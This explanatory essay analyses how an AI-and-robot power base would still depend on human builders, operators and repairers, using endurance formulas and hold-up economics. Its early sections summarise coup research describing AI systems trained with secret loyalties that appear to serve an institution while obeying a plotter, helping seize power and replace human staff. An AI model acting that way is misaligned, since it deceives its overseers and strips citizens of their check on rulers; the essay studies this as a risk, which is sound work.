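# One-time and ongoing dependence on human labour in building an automated power base

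## Why rulers have needed other people, and what automation could change

A power base is the stock of equipment and systems through which a group produces goods, governs and enforces its will. For a modern state it includes factories, power stations, weapons, surveillance networks and the offices that collect taxes and issue orders. Until now every such base has needed a large staff. In an automated power base, software and robots would do most or all of the staff's work, so a ruler, a company or a small group could hold power with the support of far fewer people. People would still have to build the machines, and would probably have to keep them running for some time. Whether that need gives people any lasting influence over the owner depends as much on which work requires them, and for how long, as on politics.

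Artificial intelligence (AI) makes computing central to such a base. AI models are trained and run on specialised chips called accelerators, which are made in factories called fabs. Data centres house large numbers of accelerators and supply them with electricity and cooling. The base also includes power stations, plants that make machines and spare parts, robots for physical work, and weapons such as armed drones. Surveillance equipment collects images and messages for software to sort through. Administration covers the records, payments, permits and orders through which a government acts. Few groups own all of this. For example, a well-armed army may buy its software from an AI company that owns data centres but no weapons.

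### Refusal, delay, strikes and taxes

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone. In a passage from her essay "On Violence", quoted at the start of Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs "a power basis—the secret police and its net of informers". The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor from violence and might let one man kill any opponent.

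The dependence is easiest to see in an army. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explained it in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, the outcome of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Almost nobody in an army wants to fight comrades, and everybody wants to end up on the winning side. So long as each soldier expects the others to defend the government, each will defend it, even if most of them dislike it. A plotter tries to change that expectation. He might seize a radio station and announce a believable victory, or gather the senior officers, tell them that all of them have already agreed, and wait for somebody to object. If nobody does, the coup has largely succeeded. A tenth of an army can prevail in this way over a majority that would have preferred the old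 government, because members of the majority cannot safely ask one another what they think.

The same mechanism protects a government that soldiers regard as lawful. Davidson noted that US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to overturn the legal order could expect little help from them.

Officials can resist more quietly. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that government employees have discretion over how they carry out an order, and can also refuse or expose it. Staff shortages also restrain governments, which often have legal powers but too few people to use them. The rest of society can withhold its work too. Davidson recalled a case in Ghana in which officers took power but met such widespread discontent that they handed the country back to a more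 democratic government. Controlling the army was not enough, because the country could not function well unless many other people did their part.

Taxes give rulers another, perhaps more durable, reason to care about the people they rule. In the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar observes that healthier and happier people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. Even a selfish government therefore has some interest in their welfare. Governments that live off oil or minerals often lack that incentive and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect a similar effect if a government could get most of its revenue from AI companies.

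Rulers' need for other people's cooperation has never guaranteed good government. According to the profile, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and all of those countries depend on human soldiers, officials and workers. A ruler needs enough people in the right positions, and can often buy their help or frighten them into giving it. Still, the need for staff limits what a ruler can do and makes it harder to do.

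### Staff that obey one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove even this limit. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. When they published in April 2025, they described such systems as far beyond any that existed.

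The argument is that human staff give their allegiance for reasons and can withdraw it, whereas a developer could train AI systems to obey one person or a small group whatever the order. Once such systems can do the staff's work, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The authors estimate that if AI came to use computing as efficiently as a human brain does, a company in 2030 could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. For physical labour, they cite Todd (2025), who put the cost of a humanoid robot at roughly $18 an hour and thought mass production could bring it below $1.

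The leader might be able to do all of this in secret. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else, and a handful of executives or officials could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. Human staff make secrecy harder because they see what is being done and can tell others. Raising a private army today takes many people a long time, and word gets out well before the army could challenge a national one. If machines could design and manufacture weapons without human workers, secrecy would become far easier. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, since AI workers could replace the strikers. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup.

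Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect developers to face pressure to build systems that follow the law, especially for military use, but they doubt that the pressure will hold. A head of state who formally commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and a war scare could lead the military to deploy robots before testing them properly. It is also unclear what an AI soldier should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Davidson added on AXRP that partial control could be enough, because a tenth of the military's systems, secretly loyal to a plotter, would win if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

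Designers could also build an automated army that, like human soldiers, would refuse some orders. Forethought's report recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and dividing control so that no single person can direct enough military AI to seize power. Replacing human staff removes their check on rulers completely only if the people who build and buy the replacements put nothing in its place, which is a reason to ask how much say those people have while they are still building them.

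### Labour as something everyone owns

The report on coups is mostly about people in key positions, such as soldiers and civil servants. Hadshar later extended the point to everyone who works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she called labour "a nonseizable, valuable good", meaning that a government can lock people up but cannot seize their capacity to work. Forced labour is an exception, but someone has to guard the labourers, and the ruler then needs the guards' cooperation. Hadshar argued that if AI could do everything of economic value, most people would have no leverage left.

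Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs. At present, many people have leverage over anyone with a large project. Hadshar's examples in the interview were launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country, all of which require the consent of many others, and this limits how outrageous the project can be. According to her written profile, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million people just to run. The Manhattan Project grew, produced the bombs and then shrank, whereas Amazon needs warehouse and delivery staff for as long as it operates.

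Automation would also change what money can buy. A billionaire who wants more work done now has to find people with the right skills, overcome their objections to the task, and manage an organisation that becomes unwieldy beyond a certain size. Across a whole economy, the supply of workers grows only as fast as the population. Hadshar argues that none of this applies to AI, because an owner with money and computing power can run more copies. The owner could then turn wealth into labour, and labour into more wealth and influence, much faster than is possible now. Hadshar concedes that a shortage of computing power could slow this loop. This limit matters more than her brief mention suggests, because people build the fabs and data centres that provide computing power.

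Hadshar's profile lists several reasons the loss of leverage could be partial: competition could keep strong AI cheap and widely available, laggards could catch up with the leading companies, and AI could make government more transparent or give citizens a more direct part in decisions. She also said in the interview that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, of a kind that has happened before. Her case depends on AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work.

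### Automation in late 2026

Software is coming close to that condition. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to an amended filing for its stock-market listing, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job, so neither percentage measures how many engineers a company could do without.

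Physical work looks very different, although robots are spreading there too. The International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counts 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. Most of these machines repeat a narrow range of movements in a setting that engineers have arranged around them, so a robot that welds car doors is no help in pouring a foundation or tracing a fault in a cooling system.

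Humanoid robots might one day do such varied work, because they can in principle use the spaces and tools that people use. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, as Reuters reported in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many of those did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data for AI models. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were running pilots with a few robots per plant, or at most a few dozen. According to the federation's account in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, which still requires a worker to steer the robot from a distance.

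Shipments have risen steeply since. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research showing that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over the year to that point. These figures may not cover the same machines as the federation's count, which leaves out consumer and military humanoids, but the change of definition is unlikely to account for the whole increase. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth. Bank of America's analysts expect shipments of 1.2 million by 2030. Investors also have some cause for caution. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the robot maker Boston Dynamics shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators slowed a rush of other listings.

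At the end of 2026, the owner of a power base could do without much human programming but would still need electricians, construction crews, machine technicians and most soldiers.

### The people who build the replacements

One scenario in the coups report describes a company whose AI automates cognitive tasks and then physical ones. The company replaces all its employees, builds a huge industrial base of factories and general-purpose robots, and uses that base to produce an army of drones when the government tries to break it up. The scenario covers the construction in one sentence. On the evidence of 2026, people would have to build the first fabs, data centres, power stations and robot plants, and while they did, the company would need them as much as any ruler has needed soldiers.

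Rulers' need for other people's labour might protect those people, if they used it to win concessions, but the need might also end. A crew that has finished building a data centre can strike without shutting it down, whereas the technicians who keep its cooling running can shut it down within a short time. Other workers are needed only when equipment wears out, or when the owner wants more of it to keep up with a rival. Does the need for builders protect anyone after construction is finished? If operators and repairers still have leverage over the owner, how long will it be before machines can do their work too?

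## Four kinds of dependence, and how to tell them apart

The owner of a data centre needs its builders, its technicians and the fab workers who make its accelerators, but for different lengths of time. These needs fall into four kinds of dependence, according to how long they last and what makes them recur.

One-time dependence is the need for people's work only until they finish a piece of capital, such as a building. Operating dependence is the need for their daily work to keep finished capital running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists labour, taxes and military service as things states draw from their citizens. These are examples of operating dependence, because a state needs them again every day or every year, however much people have already contributed.

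Replacement dependence is the need for people's work to replace capital as it wears out. Growth dependence is the need for their work to enlarge the stock of capital, for instance to keep up with a rival. The same workers often meet both needs. An owner who runs 100,000 accelerators and loses 20,000 a year has to buy 20,000 a year to maintain that number, and about 30,000 to end the year with 110,000. The fab's staff do the same work on all 30,000, but the owner could cancel the 10,000 meant for growth and still have 100,000 running.

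### The withdrawal test

We can tell these needs apart by asking how long the power base would still meet its owner's needs if a given group stopped work today. This length of time is called the power base's endurance, and it depends on what the owner is trying to do. A ruler who must match a neighbour's army may need every drone the army has, but far fewer may be enough to keep a border closed.

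If the cooling technicians walk out, the data centre's endurance may be hours or days, even though all its machines still work. If the fab workers stop instead, the data centre keeps running but loses accelerators one by one, so its endurance is more likely to be years. When labour is needed for growth, a stoppage leaves the owner with the whole existing stock, and a shortfall comes only when a rival's progress or the owner's own plans raise the requirement above that stock.

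The owner of a data centre needs construction crews until they finish it, and then not again until the building needs rebuilding. All capital wears out, so "one-time" dependence always means one-time within some period. A concrete shell may last fifty years, while an accelerator may last five. An owner who wants to survive the next two years needs chipmakers once, but an owner who wants to rule for twenty years will need them several times.

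Economists had the same trouble sorting capital by how long it lasts. The physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists, separated a farm's original advances, such as equipment, from annual ones, such as seed. David Ricardo noted that a steam engine outlasts a ship and a ship outlasts a labourer's clothing. He called long-lasting capital "fixed" and capital that needs frequent renewal "circulating", but admitted in a note that the line between them "cannot be accurately drawn". Marx quotes the note in *Capital Volume II* and objects that durability alone does not determine whether capital is fixed or circulating. The metal a factory works on may last as long as the factory's machines, but the metal is circulating capital and the machines are fixed, because they play different parts in production. The withdrawal test classifies an owner's need for people, not the capital itself, although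 how long the capital lasts still determines how often that need returns.

Nuclear engineers already calculate how long a plant can do without its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a "grace period" as the time for which a safety function holds after an accident without anybody having to act. Engineers can calculate it only after stating which accidents they are considering and how much radiation they would tolerate outside the plant. The agency advised against calling a plant "walkaway safe", because people might think the staff could really walk away, and preferred a stated duration. The same advice would improve most descriptions of automated factories and armies, because "runs without people" means little without stating for how long and after what kind of trouble.

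The British government used the word "endurance" in almost the present sense when it prepared for a coal strike in the early 1980s. The journalist Nicholas Jones quotes a member of a secret working group who reported in March 1983 that power stations could achieve nine months of endurance at very little further cost. Twelve months would cost another £70 million for coal stocks. Converting the main coal-fired stations to burn oil as well offered "indefinite endurance", at considerable expense. Extra coal gave the government more time before it needed the miners, while oil would have almost removed its need for them as long as others kept supplying the oil.

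*Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities* (Medcof, 1997) summarises a 1971 management theory by Hickson and colleagues about why some departments have more power than others. One factor is immediacy, the delay between a department stopping work and the whole firm stopping. The shorter the delay, the more influence the department has. Another factor is substitutability, or how easily the firm could get the work done elsewhere at a similar cost.

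The withdrawal test must also allow for substitutes. When one of several equally good contractors stops work, the owner calls another. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a strict version of this in a mathematical model of bargaining between people and AI systems. If the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. "This group" should therefore mean everyone who could do the work and would refuse together. Real groups are rarely that united. The 1984 coal strike was only partial, and according to History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, the coal produced by miners who kept working played a crucial part in the strikers' defeat.

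Mohseni's model represents dependence by a single number, the fraction of its full output that the AI would keep if people received less than they need to go on supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. At zero the AI depends on people completely, and at one it does not need them. This is enough for Mohseni's purpose of finding out when a bargain could leave people better off than they were before AI, but it does not show how quickly output would fall. A power base that would stop immediately and one that would run down over ten years could both end at zero, although their owners would have very different amounts of time to find other workers.

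### How long a shrinking stock lasts

When the only problem is wear, endurance follows from three quantities. Let K0 be the stock at the moment work stops and Kmin the smallest stock that meets the owner's needs. Let d be the depreciation rate, the share of the stock lost each year. If losses are always in proportion to what remains, the stock after t years is

K(t) = K0 × e^(−dt)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Endurance, T, is the time at which the stock has shrunk to Kmin. Setting K(T) equal to Kmin and taking natural logarithms, written ln, gives

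T = ln(K0/Kmin) / d

Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, needs 40,000 of them, and loses accelerators at a rate of 20% a year. These are illustrative inputs, not measured failure rates. About 82,000 are left after one year, 67,000 after two, 55,000 after three and 45,000 after four. The endurance is ln(100,000/40,000) / 0.2, or about 4.6 years.

The formula treats the loss as continuous. Each day's failures come out of a slightly smaller stock, so a full year removes about 18% of the accelerators rather than 20%. If exactly 20% were lost every year, d would be 0.223 and the answer would be 4.1 years.

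Doubling the stockpile extends the endurance by ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years, regardless of the starting size, because a larger stockpile also loses more machines each year. Halving the failure rate, by contrast, doubles the endurance.

| Accelerators at the start | Endurance at 20% lost a year | Endurance at 10% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 200,000 | 8.0 years | 16.1 years |
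| 400,000 | 11.5 years | 23.0 years |
| 800,000 | 15.0 years | 30.0 years |

An owner who wants to outlast the chipmakers should therefore look for longer-lasting chips, or ways to manage with fewer, before buying another few hundred thousand. Halving the number required adds the same 3.5 years as doubling the number owned. If the requirement rises with a rival's strength, all these figures overstate how long the owner can hold out.

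A constant yearly percentage loss often describes a large collection of machines well, even if each one works perfectly until the day it breaks. Hulten (2008) explains why in *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right*. Suppose a firm buys 100 identical machines. Some get heavier use, worse maintenance or an accident, so they leave service at different times and the group's capacity falls gradually. The more varied the equipment, the closer the total comes to losing a constant percentage a year. This approximation is worse at the start, when few machines have reached the end of their lives. In one standard retirement pattern that Hulten discusses, only 2% of the machines leave service during the first half of their average lifetime.

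### Failures that the formula misses

Age matters most when an owner bought everything at once. Suppose each accelerator works for exactly five years, which is also the average lifetime in the example above. If all 100,000 went into service on the day the chipmakers stopped, the owner would have every one of them for five years and then none. A stockpile built in one hurried programme could therefore last well and then fail with little warning. If the owner had instead bought them evenly over the previous five years, a fifth of the original number would fail each year, and the stock would fall to 40,000 after three years. The average lifetime is the same in each case, but endurance is 5 years for the single purchase, 3 years for the even purchases and 4.6 years with the formula.

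The formula also assumes that machines fail independently, but a leak, a power surge or a faulty software update can take out a whole hall. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators stand in ten halls of 10,000, and each hall fails as a unit at the same rate of 20% a year. The owner falls below 40,000 when the seventh hall fails. On average that takes about five and a half years, slightly longer than before, but the time varies widely. There is about a one in ten chance that it happens within three years, compared with practically none if the accelerators failed independently. The average is therefore a poor guide for an owner who needs the accelerators to last a given time.

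The worst omission is a single essential part, because a system's endurance is limited by whichever essential part runs out first. A data centre with enough accelerators for five years but enough coolant for only five months has an endurance of five months, unless somebody or something can supply more coolant.

British planners noticed this with coal. Power stations need ancillary materials as well as fuel, and in February 1983 an MP asked the energy secretary what guidance he had given on holding extra stocks of them. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, gives the reply that this was a matter for the electricity board. But ministers were paying attention, since the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for *Power Station Endurance* lists a minute on ancillaries from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the prime minister.

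A stock can also be in the wrong place. During the miners' strike, coal at the pitheads did not count towards the power stations' endurance in the way that coal beside the boilers did, because people still had to move it. The BBC's *Thatcher wanted troops to move coal in miners' strike* describes plans to use soldiers to bring coal from the pitheads to the power stations. Moving half a million tonnes a week would have taken 4,000 to 5,000 lorry journeys a day, and officials feared that power station workers would refuse to handle the coal.

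### Chips, model weights, warheads, drones and a password

How long a stockpile of chips lasts depends on what the owner does with the spares. In the main example, all 100,000 accelerators were running and wearing out together. Suppose instead that the owner runs only 40,000 and stores the other 60,000, and that chips in storage do not deteriorate. About 8,000 of the running chips fail each year, so the spares last seven and a half years. Doubling the total to 200,000 would raise that to twenty years, far more than the formula gives. But unless a robot can move chips from the warehouse to the racks, the owner has reduced dependence on the fab by depending more on technicians.

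Better software can also make a chip stockpile last longer. Fortune (2025) reported an argument from the research firm Alpine Macro that newer software makes Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old chip, perform two to three times as well as it did at first. If the owner's workload stayed the same, doubling performance would halve the number of chips needed and add 3.5 years to the endurance in the main example. However, Alpine Macro was writing for investors worried about how fast chips lose value, and its claim is about how useful an old chip can be, not how long it survives. The gain also happens only once, and wouldn't be available if the chips were already running the best software when the fab stopped.

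A trained model comes closer than almost anything else to pure one-time dependence. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, do not wear out, and the owner can copy them perfectly onto a new drive when an old one starts to fail. The researchers who trained the model could all resign without making it any worse. But the model cannot run without working accelerators and electricity, so the power base lasts only as long as its hardware. If rivals keep improving their models, the owner may also want the researchers back to train the next one, which is growth dependence.

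Many nuclear warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to increase the force of the explosion. Half of any quantity of tritium decays in about 12.3 years, a loss of some 5.5% a year. The amount a warhead needs is secret, but if a design required 70% of its original load, the formula would give an endurance of a little over six years. Physics fixes the loss rate, so careful handling can't slow it. Having more warheads wouldn't help either, because those filled on the same day would all fall below the requirement on the same day. Someone could gather the remaining gas into fewer warheads, but that also takes skilled work. So even after the builders have finished, the warhead's owner has a replacement dependence with a known date.

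Drones may last for years in storage, but an army at war can use them up in weeks, and some are built to fly into their targets. Marx's point about metal applies here, since the same drone is durable equipment on a quiet border and closer to ammunition at the front. Battle losses also depend more on the enemy than on the size of the fleet. If an army needs 40,000 drones and loses 1,000 a day, a fleet of 100,000 will meet that need for 60 days and a fleet of 200,000 for 160. A large reserve therefore provides much more time against steady losses than against wear, at least until the enemy adapts. An owner who depended on drone makers only for occasional replacements in peacetime may depend on them every week once fighting starts.

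The last case is a sole password holder, such as an administrator who alone can unlock the system that gives a drone army its orders. She does no daily work, so she would look unimportant on an ordinary staffing chart. But if she refuses to help, endurance ends the next time anybody needs to change the orders, which could be tonight. Her refusal could therefore do damage as fast as an operator's, but the dependence is one-time because she can end it in a few seconds by telling somebody the password. If the system instead required a new code every morning that only she could generate, the owner would have an operating dependence.

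So whenever the withdrawal test gives a short time, we also need to ask what the group would have to finish before the owner could do without it. The first version of the administrator would have to finish only a sentence. A cooling technician may have to keep working for an entire career, or until someone builds a robot that can do the same job.

### Jobs that law or habit protects

Some people stay in their jobs even though the machines would run without them. New Jersey has long required attendants to pump petrol, while drivers in neighbouring states fill their own tanks. If the attendants walked out, the pumps would still work, and only the law would stop customers from using them.

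Licensing rules protect workers as long as somebody can enforce them. An ordinary company may have to close a plant when its licensed operators leave, even if the equipment could safely run for another month. A ruler who has just overthrown the constitution is unlikely to follow the rule. An assessment of who can hold power should therefore consider what would happen if the owner ignored it. Comparing that with what would happen if the owner obeyed shows how much the workers' position depends on courts and inspectors.

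Dependence that is only habit is harder to identify from outside. Google's engineers approve the code that AI writes, but a rule requiring approval doesn't show that the code would fail without it. The engineers might catch serious faults every day or mostly confirm that the code is fine. Comparing the faults they catch with those that automated checks would have caught could largely show which is true, without a strike. Where reviewers do catch serious faults, the dependence is real, though the damage from stopping review may take weeks or months to appear.

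Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI edited by Ajeya Cotra, applies a version of the withdrawal test to all of humanity by asking whether AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This tests for self-sufficiency, the state in which machines can run, repair, replace and multiply themselves with no human work. The newsletter distinguishes keeping the machines running through repair and replacement from increasing their number. It predicts a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

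The newsletter also points to a case between real need and mere habit. AI might be able to operate the robots that maintain power stations while people still do the work, because nobody has installed enough robots. If everyone died at once, AI might struggle to build and deploy those robots in time. An owner facing a strike would have an easier time, since other people could still help. The outcome then depends on whether replacements can arrive before the station stops running. A station that can run for two months without its maintenance crew is in no danger if robots take two weeks to install, but is in serious trouble if they take two years. The crew does necessary work in both cases, but its absence would leave the owner short of power only in the second.

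## How finishing the capital changes who has leverage

Workers can be necessary to a power base and still have little leverage over its owner. Their leverage depends on how much a walkout would harm the owner, how soon the owner could replace them, and whether they can all refuse to work at the same time. Once builders finish a piece of capital, they can no longer harm the owner by walking out, but the workers who operate it can do serious harm that way.

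### What a walkout costs the owner

Even one worker without a union has some leverage. Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, models a firm that negotiates with each employee separately and can reopen the terms repeatedly. When an employee quits, the firm loses the output that employee added and is in a weaker bargaining position with everyone who stays. Suppose a data centre employs ten cooling technicians and needs nine. If one quits, the cooling keeps running, but any of the other nine could then stop it by leaving, and could ask for more money. In the version of the paper published in 2000, Wolinsky stresses that the firm also has opportunities to replace its workers. A technician who can be replaced within days gains very little leverage by threatening to quit.

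Workers can demand far more if they act together when their employer has already invested and still needs their labour. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a farmer who has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that is ripe and worth $400,000. Picking would normally cost $45,000 and transport $5,000, leaving a $50,000 return on the farmer's capital. The pickers form a union and demand $390,000. If the farmer agrees, he keeps only $5,000 after transport, but he would get nothing if the peaches rotted.

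The pickers' demand works because peaches spoil quickly, the union can keep other pickers out, and all the pickers refuse to work at the same time. If the crop kept as well as coal does, the farmer could wait. The demand works only once, since a farmer who expected it again would not grow another crop.

A simple formula combines endurance with the time it takes to find replacements. Suppose a plant earns its owner y a year, can run for T years without its operators, and would take R years to restaff. If R is longer than T, a walkout costs the owner about

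loss = y × (R − T)

and if R is shorter, it costs nothing. A plant that earns 10 a year, stops at once and takes six months to restaff would lose 5. With three months of endurance it would lose 2.5. Stockpiling fuel lengthens T, and training a reserve crew shortens R. If nobody could ever replace the operators, the owner would lose everything the plant had still to earn after its endurance ran out.

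The formula leaves out force. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler) distinguishes potential bargaining power, which comes from withholding something the other side wants, from the power a party can actually use. Laws, earlier commitments and coercion can make usable power smaller than potential power. A technician who could stop a ruler's data centre has great potential power, but may not dare to use it if the ruler can imprison strikers.

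### Sunk costs and hold-up

The farmer was in trouble because $300,000 had already gone into the crop. That money was a sunk cost, meaning it could not be recovered. Economists call it a hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has sunk its investment.

Klein and colleagues show how to measure the amount at risk. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to operate, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day. Keeping it there still leaves the owner $3,000 a day better off than moving it ($5,500 minus $1,500 minus $1,000). If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can cut its payment almost to that level and take nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. If there is no second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

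The press owner can also pressure the publisher for more money, because a newspaper has to come out every morning. The owner could invent a breakdown or exaggerate the cost of maintenance. Courts offer limited protection because such claims are hard to disprove. Even a plainly illegal threat to remove the press could work, since the publisher would lose money while waiting for a judge.

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the loss of competition that tends to follow a specialised investment. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, illustrate it with General Motors. Before 1919 the company bought car bodies from several suppliers. Demand then grew enough to require large new body plants, and General Motors signed a ten-year contract with one supplier, Fisher Body. Fisher had the right to choose where to build its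 plants, so the two firms had to negotiate over each new one. In 1926, after a tense dispute about whether to put a very large plant in Detroit or Flint, General Motors took Fisher over.

Williamson also pointed out that people learn things on a job that outsiders do not know. Many crews may be equally qualified to start a project, but after two years only the crew that did the work knows where the pipes run and which valve sticks. Its members are then harder to replace, even if the labour market has not changed.

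An owner can resist this by paying for an alternative. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the buyer sometimes subsidises a second supplier even when one could do the work, because a supplier with a competitor risks losing the sale if it holds out for more. For the same reason, the owner of a data centre might maintain a set of mostly idle robots that could take over from the technicians.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

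Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) set out a well-known theory in international business of how leverage fades after construction. A poor country with copper or oil needs a foreign company to develop the deposit. The company gets generous terms because it could invest elsewhere or has skills that the country lacks. Once it has sunk its money into the project, it can't take the mine or well away, and the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or seize the project. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain. Eden and her co-authors describe two other changes that help the government. It may come to resent large profits going abroad, and local firms may learn enough to replace the foreign company.

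The company is in much the same position as a construction crew. Before the mine exists, the company can refuse to build it. Afterwards, it keeps leverage only if the government needs something else from it, such as the ability to run the mine or sell the copper. The comparison is imperfect, because the foreign company usually owns what it has built and can lose it, whereas the crew should already have been paid.

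Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, give Vernon's idea a mathematical basis. In their model, a foreign company takes a share of a resource's profits out of the country. Up to a point, a larger share benefits both sides because it gives the company a reason to invest more. Beyond that point, a larger share benefits the company at the country's expense. As the country develops, it needs the company's skills less, and their interests diverge at a smaller share. Both sides can therefore foresee, when they negotiate, that a deal that suits them now will later look too generous to the government.

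The theory fitted the early 1970s, when many governments nationalised foreign mines and oil fields, but it did much worse elsewhere. Eden and her co-authors report that many case studies found companies kept their bargaining power and the bargains "seldom obsolesced". Kobrin's 1987 research found little sign that manufacturers' bargaining power faded, particularly in high-technology industries. Vachani studied foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985 and found that those with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to protect their position over time.

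Bennett and Sharpe (1979) found the opposite shift in Mexico's car industry. The government's bargaining power over foreign carmakers was strongest before they entered, because they wanted access to the market. The carmakers gained power once they had built close relations with local suppliers and other firms. The promise of further technology also kept the government interested in them.

Even in mining, the outcome depended on what a company had done beforehand. Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. According to Moran's study, Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing.

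Eden and her co-authors conclude that Vernon's model describes a useful but rare case within a wider process of repeated political bargaining. Vernon thought the friendly relations of the 1990s were temporary. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000), a review of his books, he expected governments to ask established companies, "What have you done for me lately?" A company has a good answer if it can offer new technology, but not if its only contribution was a finished mine.

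The criticism shows that completion weakens only the leverage builders had from the unfinished work. Carmakers kept supplying Mexico with designs and technology, so they kept leverage. Engineers who design each new generation of chips are more like the carmakers, while a construction crew with nothing further to supply is more like Vernon's original mining company.

### A plant that yields 100

A small example shows how finishing a plant affects the leverage of its builders and operators. The plant will yield 100 over its life, and its materials cost 40. The owner and the workers each get nothing without a deal, and they split equally whatever a deal adds. The workers have no better use for their time, so their pay is also their gain. The first case covers the builders and assumes that the plant will run by itself.

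If the builders bargain before the owner has bought anything, a deal is worth 100 minus 40, or 60, and each side can get 30. If the builders make a new demand after finishing the plant, they get nothing. The owner has a working plant whether or not they agree, so there is nothing to split.

The builders have the most leverage just before the plant is finished. If they stop work when the owner has spent all 40 but the plant still doesn't run, a deal is worth the full 100 and they can win 50. This assumes that the half-built plant has no resale value and that no other crew can finish it. Competition usually weakens the second assumption, because construction equipment and skills can move between sites. Klein and colleagues note that the equipment for building oil refineries is not specialised to any one refinery. This mobility also lets the builders find other customers.

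Now suppose the builders' work is free but the plant needs human operators. If the operators bargain before the owner buys the materials, a deal is worth 60 and they get 30. If they bargain afterwards, the owner has already spent 40 on the materials, so a deal is worth 100 and they get 50. The owner also gets 50, but only 10 of that is left after the cost of the materials.

| Who bargains, and when | Value of a deal | Workers win | Owner keeps |
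|---|---|---|---|
| Builders, before the owner buys materials | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Builders, materials bought but plant unfinished | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Builders, after finishing the plant | 0 | 0 | 60, less any pay already agreed |
| Operators, before the owner buys materials | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Operators, after the plant is finished | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The exact numbers depend on assuming an equal split. If the workers took a third of what a deal adds, the operators would get 20 before the plant is finished and 33 after. But as long as the workers get some share, finishing the plant strengthens the operators and ends the builders' ability to make new demands.

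The operators' bargaining power can prevent the owner from building at all. A plant that yielded 70 would be worth more than the 40 spent on materials, but the owner would get only 35. With an equal split and no binding agreement, the owner will build only if the plant yields at least 80. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, proves the general result that if a union has any power and the two sides cannot bind themselves in advance, the firm invests less, as though capital cost more than its actual price. The effect is smaller if the owner can resell the capital. If the owner could recover 20 by selling the materials, the plant would need to yield only 60.

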